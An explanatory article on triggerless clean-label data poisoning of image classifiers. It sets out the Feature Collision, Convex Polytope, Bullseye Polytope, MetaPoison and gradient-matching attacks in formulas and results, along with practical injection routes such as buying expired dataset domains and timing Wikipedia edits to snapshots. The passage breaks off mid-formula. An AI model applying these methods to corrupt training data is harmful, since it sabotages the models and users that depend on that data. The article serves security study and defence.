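# Triggerless data poisoning attacks and defences based on outlier detection

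## How poisoned training data can misdirect a model without a trigger

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. In a triggerless attack, the error is on one particular input, called the target. The attacker changes only a small number of training samples and does not modify the target.

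CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. An attacker might want a model trained on it to call one particular photograph of a frog a ship. The attacker alters 500 of the training photographs of ships, shifting each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255 (written 8/255). The pictures still look like ships and are still correctly labelled "ship". Someone then trains a model on all 50,000 images in the ordinary way. If the attack works, the model recognises other frogs and ships as well as it should, but calls that one frog a ship.

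The frog and ship are an illustration, but the two limits are the usual ones. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) set them at 500 images and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 part of a benchmark for comparing attacks. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a way of cleaning poisoned data, still uses 500 poisons, at limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255. The frog and ship pairing comes from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which used much smaller experiments, with five altered ships in a set of 500 images and a looser limit of about 25/255.

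The altered images are the poisons. The clean photographs they were made from are the base images, and their class (ship, in this case) is the base class. Researchers call such poisons clean-label because their labels still look correct to a person.

### How a training sample pulls on a model

A neural network turns an image into a label by passing its pixel values through layers of arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic, the weights, start out random, and training adjusts them. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a sample: it is high when the network gives little probability to the sample's label. The gradient of the loss is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, so training steps the opposite way. In symbols, one step is

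$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \theta_\tau - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_\tau)$$

where $\theta_\tau$ stands for all the weights at step $\tau$, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss over the training samples, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the length of the step.

That gradient is a sum of contributions from all the samples, so each sample pulls the weights slightly in its own direction. An unconstrained attacker could simply add the frog photograph to the training set with the label "ship". *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that the network would then learn the wrong answer along with everything else. But a person checking the data would see a frog labelled as a ship, so the poisons have to pull the weights in the same direction while looking like ships.

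Another explanation uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before its final layer. The final layer assigns a label based on these numbers, which act as coordinates in a space where images the network handles alike lie close together. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write that the attacker fills the region around the target with samples from the base class, hoping the model will assign the whole region, including the target, to that class.

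How well an attacker can predict the model's features depends on how the victim trains it. In from-scratch training, every layer starts from random weights, so the features form during training and the poisons affect them. In transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on other data, keeps it fixed, and trains only a new final layer, so an attacker with the same pretrained network can compute the features exactly. Fine-tuning lies between the two because the victim starts from a pretrained network but also updates its earlier layers.

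People use transfer learning because it needs less data. With only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, Schwarzschild and colleagues got 80% test accuracy from a pretrained ResNet-18, a common image network, and 60% from one trained from scratch. They also fairly criticized early poisoning papers for using the term "transfer learning" loosely. In several of those papers, the data for the second stage of training overlapped with the pretraining data, but people don't use pretrained networks that way in practice.

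### What each side knows and may change

Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can alter a small part of the training images. A human inspector checks the whole training set and finds nothing wrong with the labels. The developers train the system, check it on validation images and deploy it. The system works normally on other luggage but classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

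The attacker in this setting may change pixels in a few training images, but may not change labels, touch the target at test time, or interfere with the training run. Two budgets limit the pixel changes. The poison budget is the number or share of training samples the attacker may alter, such as 500 or 1% in the CIFAR-10 example. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, such as 8/255. This second budget is meant to keep the poisons clean-label, but a large enough $\varepsilon$ defeats that purpose. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that one attack published as clean-label had turned a cat into something unrecognisable.

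Papers differ on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, common for transfer learning, the attacker has the network whose features the victim will use. For from-scratch training, Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its starting weights, the order in which it will see the images, or the random crops and flips that developers usually apply to them. The attacker therefore computes the poisons on their own network, called a surrogate model, and relies on the poisons also working on the victim's model. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the architecture either. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) assumes a stronger attacker, as a test of a defence should, who also knows the training procedure and the defence but cannot influence the random choices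 made during training.

The defender has the complete training set and can inspect it, or the model, at any stage, but does not have the target. Without it, the defender has nothing to compare suspicious samples against and cannot know which class the attacker has picked or whether there has been an attack. Yang and colleagues also assume that the defender has no separate data known to be clean, although *SAGE* starts from a set of verified examples.

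This threat model slightly favours the attacker because the target is a single image file. A real bag or car looks different in every photograph, so an attacker who wants it misclassified must succeed on pictures that have not been taken yet. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image, the success rate of one early attack fell from 92% to 7%. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) addresses the harder problem where the attacker has a limited number of views of an object and needs the poisons to work for all the others.

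### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker's task has an exact mathematical form. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, for a single target, it is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The lower line describes the victim's training. The $N$ training images $x_i$ have labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the attacker's change to image $i$. The network's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$ is $F(x,\theta)$, and $L$ is the loss. "Arg min" means the weights that minimise the expression after it, so $\theta(\Delta)$ is the model the victim gets by training on data altered by $\Delta$.

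The upper line describes the attacker. The target is $x^t$ (the frog), and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants it to receive (ship). The loss in this line, called the adversarial loss, is small when the victim's finished model classifies the frog as a ship. The attacker looks for the $\Delta$ that minimizes this loss within the two budgets. $\Delta_i$ must be zero for all but $P$ of the images, and no entry of any $\Delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in absolute value.

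This is a two-level (or bilevel) problem because one minimisation sits inside another. It is very hard to solve because evaluating a candidate $\Delta$ requires $\theta(\Delta)$, and finding $\theta(\Delta)$ means training a model. Yang and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 run, 200 passes through the data, took 78 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, trying a thousand candidates one after another would take about 54 days. A thousand candidates would cover very little of the search space, since 500 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours have about 1.5 million values to set.

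With that many unknowns, one would normally follow a gradient instead of guessing. The attacker needs the gradient of the frog's loss with respect to each pixel in a ship, but the pixel affects that loss only through the whole training run. To compute the gradient exactly, the attacker would have to trace the effect back through every weight update, roughly 78,000 of them in a run of that length with the usual batches of 128 images. Geiping and colleagues call this intractable for deep networks. The result would also hold for only one run, while the attacker does not know the victim's starting weights and needs poisons that work for most of them.

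The problem is much easier for simple models. Goldblum and colleagues trace a line of attacks from 2012 onwards that solved the inner problem exactly, for example for support vector machines, a type of classifier older than deep learning. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still describes the two-level problem as the one most poisoning attacks have to solve. Attacks on deep networks replace it with methods that take less computation. They make the poisons' features resemble the target's, make the poisons' gradients point the same way as the gradient of the target with the wrong label, or simulate a few steps of training instead of a complete run.

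### Other attacks that go by similar names

A backdoor attack also alters the training data, but it trains the model to respond to a pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker must later add to an input. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. The attack is flexible because it works on any input with the trigger, but the attacker needs access both during data collection and when the system is in use.

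In label flipping, the attacker changes labels instead of images. A frog labelled "ship" strongly affects what the model learns, but a reviewer, or a program that compares each sample with similar ones, will catch this kind of mistake.

Availability attacks aim only to make a model perform badly in general. Goldblum and colleagues describe one on SpamBayes, an email filter. After training on messages that are marked as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, the filter gives legitimate mail higher spam scores. Evasion attacks try to fool a trained model by altering its input rather than its training data.

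### Why test accuracy gives no warning

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images it has not trained on. An availability attack noticeably lowers this accuracy, but a triggerless attack changes the answer for only one image. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so even if the target is among them, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, without any defence. The attack succeeded in 45% of cases, yet average test accuracy was 94.95%, almost the same as the 94.96% that Schwarzschild and colleagues had reported for the same network trained with a similar recipe and no poisons. A model with that accuracy already misclassifies about 500 test images, so one more error would not alert the developer.

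*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) offers a reason why the damage can stay so local. Few training samples lie near an unusual target image, so the boundary between two classes can shift there without changing how the model labels many other images. The paper advises attackers who can choose their target to pick such an image.

### How poisons could get into a dataset

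These attacks work only if the attacker can get altered images into the training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe a passive route, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for collection programs to find, and an active one, in which the attacker sends it straight to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. The passive route is limited because no single website supplies much of the data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest source for a class accounted for between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. They concluded that altering a tenth of a class, which would be 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 ship images, is already a generous budget.

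Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way round this for very large datasets. Many of these contain no images, only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains on the list have since expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different picture from the old address. The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked prices in July 2023: at least 0.01% of each dataset was for sale for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, that is some 40,000 pictures. They also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests that arrived, from which they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. (They served error messages instead.)

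The buyer of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the list. To test whether controlling the pictures was enough, Carlini and colleagues chose captions that already named the class they wanted, replaced 1,000 of the matching images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the data), and trained a model that learns to match pictures with text. The model gave the chosen image the chosen label in 60% of cases. This attack is triggerless, but it is easier than the one with the frog and the ship because the domain's owner can serve any picture and doesn't have to stay within 8/255 of the original.

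These figures are from 2022 and 2023, and prices and the list of expired domains will have changed since. The team proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. By their count, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks. But the hashes released with the large LAION datasets cover each image's address and caption, not the image itself, and three other datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes. The team also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images, and found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

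A related method poisons text data through Wikipedia's periodic snapshots. Wikipedia processes the articles for each snapshot in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit minutes before an article is processed. The edit then stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon reverts it.

### Why a poison might stand out

If neither the labels nor the test accuracy reveal the attack, the defender can still compare the training samples with one another. Outlier filters score each sample by how unusual it is and remove the most unusual ones before or during training. A poison labelled "ship" has to resemble a frog in its features or in the gradient it produces for the attack to work, and that should separate it from the other ships. Yang and colleagues argue that effective poisons do move away from their own class in this way and, because each started from a different photograph,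 away from each other too, until they are isolated. Two years earlier, Geiping and colleagues had tested a filter on features and found that their poisons were spread out much like clean images, so the filter did little better than chance. Whether a filter can detect poisons seems to depend a good deal on what it measures and when.

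## Poisons that match the target's features

Three attacks published between 2018 and 2020 use a network's features to avoid the two-level problem, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training. The attacker takes a trained network, holds its weights fixed, and changes the pixels of a few base images to control where their features lie relative to the target's. In Feature Collision, each poison has almost the same features as the target. In Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, the features of several poisons surround the target's.

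### Feature Collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced Feature Collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the network computes from an image $x$, $x^t$ the target and $b$ the base image. The poison $p$ is then

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's. The second is the squared distance between the poison's pixels and the base image's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the second term's weight.

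The computation starts from the base image, $x_0=b$, and repeats two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i=x_{i-1}-\lambda\,\nabla_x\|\phi(x_{i-1})-\phi(x^t)\|^2,\qquad x_i=\frac{\hat{x}_i+\lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The step on the left changes the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the features closest to the target's, with $\lambda$ setting the length of the step. The step on the right averages the result with the base image, which undoes part of the change.

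If the target is a frog and the base image is a ship, the original network would classify the finished poison as a frog. But the poison is in the training set with the label "ship", so training shifts the boundary between the classes until the poison is on the ship side. The target has nearly the same features, so it tends to end up on that side too.

For example, suppose a classifier's final layer takes two features and has weights $(1, 0)$ and no constant term, so an image's score equals its first feature. A positive score means "ship" and a negative score means "frog". The target's features are $(-0.5, 1)$, so its score is $-0.5$ and the classifier correctly labels it a frog.

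In a logistic classifier, the probability of "ship" for a score $s$ is $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. One training step of size 1 on a sample labelled "ship" adds $1-\sigma(s)$ times the sample's features to the weights. A poison with exactly the target's features also scores $-0.5$, and $1-\sigma(-0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the new weights are

$$(1,\,0)+0.62\times(-0.5,\,1)\approx(0.69,\,0.62)$$

The target's score is now $0.69\times(-0.5)+0.62\times 1$, or about 0.28, so the classifier labels it a ship. The score of a more typical frog at $(-1, 0)$ rises from $-1$ to $-0.69$, so it is still labelled a frog. The second feature, in which the target differs from the typical frog, had zero weight until the poison made its weight positive. Real training takes thousands of steps, and clean frogs near the target push the weights in the opposite direction.

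Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a pretrained image network that computes 2,048 features. They kept all its layers fixed except the last, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each and a single poison. They repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and the attack always succeeded. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which estimates how much each training sample influences a prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The median poisoned model gave the target's wrong class a probability of 99.6%, while test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2%. The boundary between dogs and fish turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data.

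This test was easy for the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, so it could label every training image correctly, including the poison. The team acknowledged this and wrote that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning.

### Why later tests set a hard limit on pixel changes

The $\beta$ term penalises large changes to the image but does not rule them out. If the target's features are hard to reach from a particular base image, the image that minimises the objective may no longer look like the base. The unrecognisable cat that Schwarzschild and colleagues found was a Feature Collision poison.

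A soft penalty also makes attacks hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that the original comparison between Feature Collision and Convex Polytope had applied a hard limit only to Convex Polytope. Their benchmark gives every attack the same perturbation budget. For Feature Collision, this means dropping the $\beta$ term and, after each step, clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the base image.

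They first reproduced one of the original Feature Collision tests, which used 50 poisons and retrained every layer of a small network. The attack succeeded in 92% of trials with the soft penalty and 7% with a limit of 8/255. In its original setting, Convex Polytope's success rate fell only from 88% to 80% when they lowered its limit from 25.5/255 to 8/255.

A hard limit does not always stop Feature Collision, though. Shafahi and colleagues also ran the dog and fish test with a limit of just 2/255, and the attack still succeeded every time. In that test the victim retrained only the final layer, and the photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's, so the attacker had many more pixels to adjust.

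### Convex Polytope

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's network has to compute the poisons on surrogate models, and two images whose features match in one network may not match in another. In the two-feature example, suppose the victim's network gives the poison the features $(-0.5, 0)$ instead of $(-0.5, 1)$. The same training step then leaves the weights at $(0.69, 0)$, and the target scores $-0.34$, so the network still classifies it as a frog.

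The attacker can try to make the poison match the target's features in many surrogate models at once. But each feature in each model is another number to match, so one small image has to meet thousands of constraints. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, who proposed Convex Polytope in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that such poisons start to look like the target. When they used photographs of hooks to attack a photograph of a fish, the fish's tail was visible in one poison and almost the whole fish in another.

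Their attack uses several poisons and doesn't require any of them to match the target. It only requires the target's features to be a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Geometrically, the target has to lie inside the shape whose corners are the poisons, called a convex polytope. With $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ made from base images $b_1,\dots,b_k$, and $m$ surrogate models with features $\phi^{(1)},\dots,\phi^{(m)}$, the attacker solves

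$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_j^{(i)}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\,\phi^{(i)}(p_j)\Big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}=1,\quad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The coefficients $c_j^{(i)}$ are the weights in the average, and each surrogate model has its own set. Dividing by the size of the target's features keeps a model with large feature values from dominating the sum. The last condition is the hard limit on each pixel.

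Zhu and colleagues proved that a weighted average is enough. If the target is inside the polytope, every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship". This isn't guaranteed for a target outside the polytope, because at least one linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

The two-feature example can show this with two poisons, at $(-0.1, 1.4)$ and $(-0.9, 0.6)$. Neither matches the target, but their mean is $(-0.5, 1)$, exactly the target's features. Their scores under the original weights are $-0.1$ and $-0.9$, so the multipliers $1-\sigma(s)$ are about 0.52 and 0.71. Averaging the two updates gives

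$$(1,\,0)+\tfrac12\big[0.52\times(-0.1,\,1.4)+0.71\times(-0.9,\,0.6)\big]\approx(0.65,\,0.58)$$

The target's score rises to about 0.25, almost as much as with an exact collision. The poisons now score 0.75 and $-0.24$. Their average again equals the target's score, as it must, because the score is linear and the target is the poisons' midpoint. So after one training step, the classifier labels the target a ship but still labels one of the poisons a frog.

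To solve the full problem, the attacker repeats three steps, up to 4,000 times in the original experiments:

1. Keep the poisons fixed and find the best coefficients for each surrogate model.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and move the poisons' pixels one gradient step.
3. Return any pixel that has gone past the limit to within $\varepsilon$ of its base image.

Zhu and colleagues also gave a reason these poisons should transfer better to unknown networks. Suppose an attack on the victim's model still works if the target misses its intended place by less than some distance $\rho$. After a collision attack, the target has to lie within $\rho$ of the nearest poison, so it must fall inside a ball around one point. After a polytope attack, it can lie within $\rho$ of any point in the polytope, which gives it a larger region.

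This margin matters more than the exact guarantee. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a network may compute hundreds or thousands of features, so the polytope is extremely thin in most directions. In an unfamiliar network, the target will almost never lie exactly inside it. The guarantee also applies only if the victim's model learns to label all the poisons as ships, and it often doesn't.

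The main experiment used five poisoned ship images to attack each of 50 frog images. Zhu and colleagues pretrained the victim models on 4,800 CIFAR-10 images from each class, then trained a new final layer on 500 others, including the poisons. They computed the poisons on 18 surrogate models, three versions of each of six architectures. The versions had different rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The team left dropout on while computing the poisons, so that each step used slightly different networks. Of the eight victims, six shared an architecture with the surrogates but had different weights, and two had architectures the attacker had not used. Feature Collision, computed on the same surrogates, succeeded in at most half the attacks on any victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded in close to half or more on most of them.

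Convex Polytope's advantage over Feature Collision seems to depend on using few poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues used several surrogate models to make poisons for both attacks, then tested them on architectures the attacker had not seen. With 50 poisons in a training set of 2,500, Convex Polytope succeeded in 22% of cases and Feature Collision in 19.5%. With 250 poisons, equal to the number of images in the base class, Feature Collision reached 69% and Convex Polytope 37%.

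### Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a flaw in the Convex Polytope objective. Once the target is inside the polytope, some set of coefficients reproduces its features exactly and the loss is zero. Nothing then moves the target further in, so it tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogate's features and the victim's can put it outside.

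The coefficients make this worse. They start out equal, but optimising them gives more weight to the poisons already closest to the target, so the coefficients soon become uneven. If one poison ends up with a coefficient of 0.9, the attack depends almost entirely on that poison and is close to a simple collision again.

Bullseye Polytope sets every coefficient to $1/k$ and leaves it there:

$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi^{(i)}(p_j)\Big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

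The loss is now zero only when the target is at the poisons' mean, the centre of the polytope. The attacker repeats only two steps, taking a gradient step on the pixels and then bringing them back within the limit. Centring also helps when the network is unknown. Each poison's features will differ somewhat from what the attacker intended, but these errors can partly cancel, so the mean will be off by less than a typical poison unless they all point the same way.

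This may look like Feature Collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues had in fact described the ensemble version of Feature Collision as Convex Polytope with equal coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues showed that this is wrong. Feature Collision adds up each poison's own distance from the target, whereas Bullseye Polytope measures only the distance from their mean. For a single network, with $\bar\phi$ for the mean of the poisons' features, the two are related by

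$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\|\phi(p_j)-\phi(x^t)\|^2=\|\bar\phi-\phi(x^t)\|^2+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\|\phi(p_j)-\bar\phi\|^2$$

The left side is the Feature Collision loss, and the first term on the right is the Bullseye Polytope loss, both without their constant factors. The last term is the poisons' spread around their mean, and only Feature Collision penalises this spread. The two poisons in the worked example have a Feature Collision loss of 0.32, all of it from spread, and a Bullseye Polytope loss of zero.

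Fixing the coefficients also saves a lot of time. When Aghakhani and colleagues timed Convex Polytope, computing five poisons took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, and about 15 of those hours went on the coefficients. Zhu and colleagues had expected this step to take little time, since there are only five numbers to find for each network. Over 4,000 rounds, Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes on average and Bullseye Polytope took 47. The relative gap widens with more poisons. For ten poisons and 800 rounds, the times were 603 and 7 minutes.

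Bullseye Polytope's gain in success rate over Convex Polytope was smaller when the victim trained only a final layer. Aghakhani and colleagues used the same frogs, ships and victim models as in the earlier experiment. After 800 rounds, attacks with five poisons succeeded 42.5% of the time with Bullseye Polytope and 37.25% with Convex Polytope. A variant called BP-3x computes each poison's features three times with different random dropout and averages them, because a single draw makes the loss very noisy. Over a full run, which took 88 minutes, its success rate averaged 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's.

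The team tried nine other fixed sets of coefficients, from very uneven to nearly equal, to find out whether the improvement came from centring the target or just from fixing the coefficients. More even sets generally did better, especially against architectures the attacker had not used. The team measured evenness by entropy, which is 2.32 for five equal coefficients. In Convex Polytope, entropy settled at around 1.70, about what an equal split among just over three poisons would give. This experiment is better evidence for centring than the paper's theoretical argument. The team argued that because shuffled training does not depend on the order of the samples, the model's answer depends only on a mean of some features of the poisons, but they acknowledged that these may not be the features the network computes.

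The attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. A larger perturbation budget also helped, but the gains levelled off. With five poisons, success rose from 4.5% at a budget of about 2.5/255 to 33% at about 8/255 and 40% at about 13/255, then stayed near 40% even at six times that budget. Attacks usually failed because clean frog images in the victim's training set lay very close to the target. In these cases, the victim's model often classified some of the poisons as frogs too. Additional poisons can outnumber those clean images, but larger pixel changes don't move the clean images away from the target. Several outlier filters are also designed to detect images labelled "ship" among so many frogs.

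The frog and ship pair was a little easier to attack than most. BP-3x succeeded in 47.25% of attacks on that pair and 40.83% over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The surrogates' training data had a larger effect on success. When the surrogates shared no training images with the victim's pretrained network, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%.

Because the objective uses a mean, the attacker can also replace the target's features with the mean features of several photographs of the same object. Aghakhani and colleagues tried this with 14 cars photographed from all sides. Using five views of a car instead of one, with the number of poisons kept at five, raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%.

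### What happens when the victim retrains the features

All three attacks assume that the victim's features stay close to those the attacker computed. Transfer learning comes closest to meeting this assumption. The features are fixed and the final layer is linear, so the geometric argument applies directly. Goldblum and colleagues point out that most transfer learning starts from a few standard public models. An attacker can download a large collection of them and compute poisons that collide with the target in all of them, without knowing which one a victim will choose.

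In fine-tuning, the earlier layers also change, so training can fit a poison without moving the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the features of a small CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning it with one poison. The poison overlapped the target before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it was back among the images of its own class, and the target had not moved. They attribute this to flaws in the early layers, which the pixel changes exploit and which training on the correctly labelled poison repairs.

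In the two-feature example, suppose fine-tuning moves the poison's features to $(1, 0)$, a typical place for a ship. The classifier already labels the poison correctly, and one more step changes the weights to about $(1.27, 0)$. The target's score falls from $-0.5$ to $-0.63$, so the poison makes the classifier slightly more certain that the target is a frog.

To get round this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, before computing the poison. They also used about 50 poisons made from different base images. The early layers then could not easily separate all the poisons from the target, and fine-tuning moved the target into the base class along with them. About 60% of attacks succeeded when birds were the targets and dogs the base class. In the team's test, the attack failed when they left out the blending, the variety of base images or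 the feature matching.

But blending at 30% can change a pixel value by up to 76 out of 255, far more than a limit of 8/255 allows. The test in which Feature Collision fell from 92% to 7% used the same blending on a network with all its layers retrained, so losing most of the blended image probably explains much of the drop.

Zhu and colleagues handled fine-tuning differently. When they surrounded the target only in the final features, almost no attacks succeeded. They then applied the objective at several depths of the network at once, to surround the target in the outputs of earlier layers too. This raised the success rate above 60% for victims that shared an architecture with one of the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design differs considerably from the surrogates', remained hard to attack.

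Bullseye Polytope's advantage over Convex Polytope was larger here than in transfer learning. When both were applied at several depths, BP-3x's success rate was 26.75 percentage points higher, averaged over eight victim models. It took 98 minutes per target, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope. Both attacks were stopped after 1,500 rounds to save time, which favours the one that converges faster. GoogLeNet again resisted both attacks.

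Fine-tuning starts from features that the attacker can approximate, but training from scratch does not. When the benchmark trained networks from scratch, all three attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials on CIFAR-10, although Bullseye Polytope reached 44% on TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. *MetaPoison* (2020) described feature collision as the dominant approach to clean-label poisoning at the time and reported the first success against networks trained from scratch. Later attacks on such networks match gradients instead of features. The two are closely related in the final layer, because a sample's gradient there is its features multiplied by a number that depends on its score and label.

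## Poisons that match the target's gradient

Feature matching rarely works when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker can't predict which features the network will learn. The training process is easier to predict. The network learns its features through a long series of gradient steps, and each poison contributes to those steps, so an attacker can target the steps instead of the features.

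### Early approximations

Back-gradient methods train a model, then trace each pixel's effect back through the weight updates. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues applied one to deep networks, tracing back through 60 to 200 updates. *MetaPoison* reports that the attack worked on simple models but not on deep ones, and that the team concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms.

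Influence functions, which Koh and Liang used in the same year, start from a finished model instead. They estimate how the loss on one input would change if a training sample $z$ counted slightly more. Writing $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial loss, the estimate is proportional to

$$-\nabla L_{\text{adv}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature around the finished weights. The estimate is only good while the weights stay near those values, so it suits a final layer on fixed features better than a network trained from scratch. Without $H^{-1}$, the expression is just the inner product of two gradients, which is close to what gradient matching uses.

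### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* also simulates training, but only two steps of it. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0;\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1;\Delta)$$

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\mu\,\nabla_\Delta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The first line is two ordinary training steps on data that includes the poisons. The second changes the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss after those two steps, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change.

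The team stopped so early for two reasons. First, most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, while numerical error grows with each further step. Second, an exact gradient for one complete run would fit that run too closely, and the victim's run will be different. In their tests, a single step gave weaker poisons, two to nine steps gave poisons of about the same strength, and twelve gave slightly stronger ones.

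Poisons computed on one network at one stage of training don't work on others. The attacker therefore averages the adversarial loss over 24 surrogate models at different stages. The first is untrained, the second has trained for one pass through the data, and so on. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more pass on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the last stage starts again from new random weights. In a test on 100 victims, restarting surrogates this way raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

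The poisons have only a small effect on any one training step. In a test with an airplane as the target and frogs as the base class, they lowered the adversarial loss on the surrogate networks from about 9 to about 4, while a network misclassifies the target only when this loss is below zero. The poisons still worked on victim networks because their small effects add up over thousands of steps.

In these 2020 experiments, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 gave success rates between 40% and 90%, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Some conditions helped the attacker. The attacker could change pixels by up to 8/255 and also shift an image's colours, within a separate limit. The 500 poisons were a subset of 5,000 computed together, which the team found worked better than computing only 500. The victim networks were also trained without data augmentation (random crops and flips), although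 adding it reduced success only moderately.

The attack also worked in fine-tuning, where about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough to reach 100% success. The features of these poisons did not collide with the target's, so a filter that looks for such collisions could miss them.

Computing 500 poisons for a small network took about six hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues put this at the equivalent of about 8,900 passes through the training data. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, would take more than 500 days on one of their graphics processors.

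### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *MetaPoison* as lead authors, dropped the simulated steps. Their method starts from a condition that would make the attack work if it held throughout training:

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\;\approx\;\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The left side is the gradient the victim would get from the frog labelled "ship". The right side is the average gradient from the $P$ poisons, which are ships with the correct label. If the two were equal at every step, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled frog.

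Gradients vary enormously in size over a training run, so no fixed set of poisons can match the target's gradient at every stage. The attacker settles for matching its direction. With $g_t$ for the target's gradient and $g_p(\Delta)$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients, the objective is

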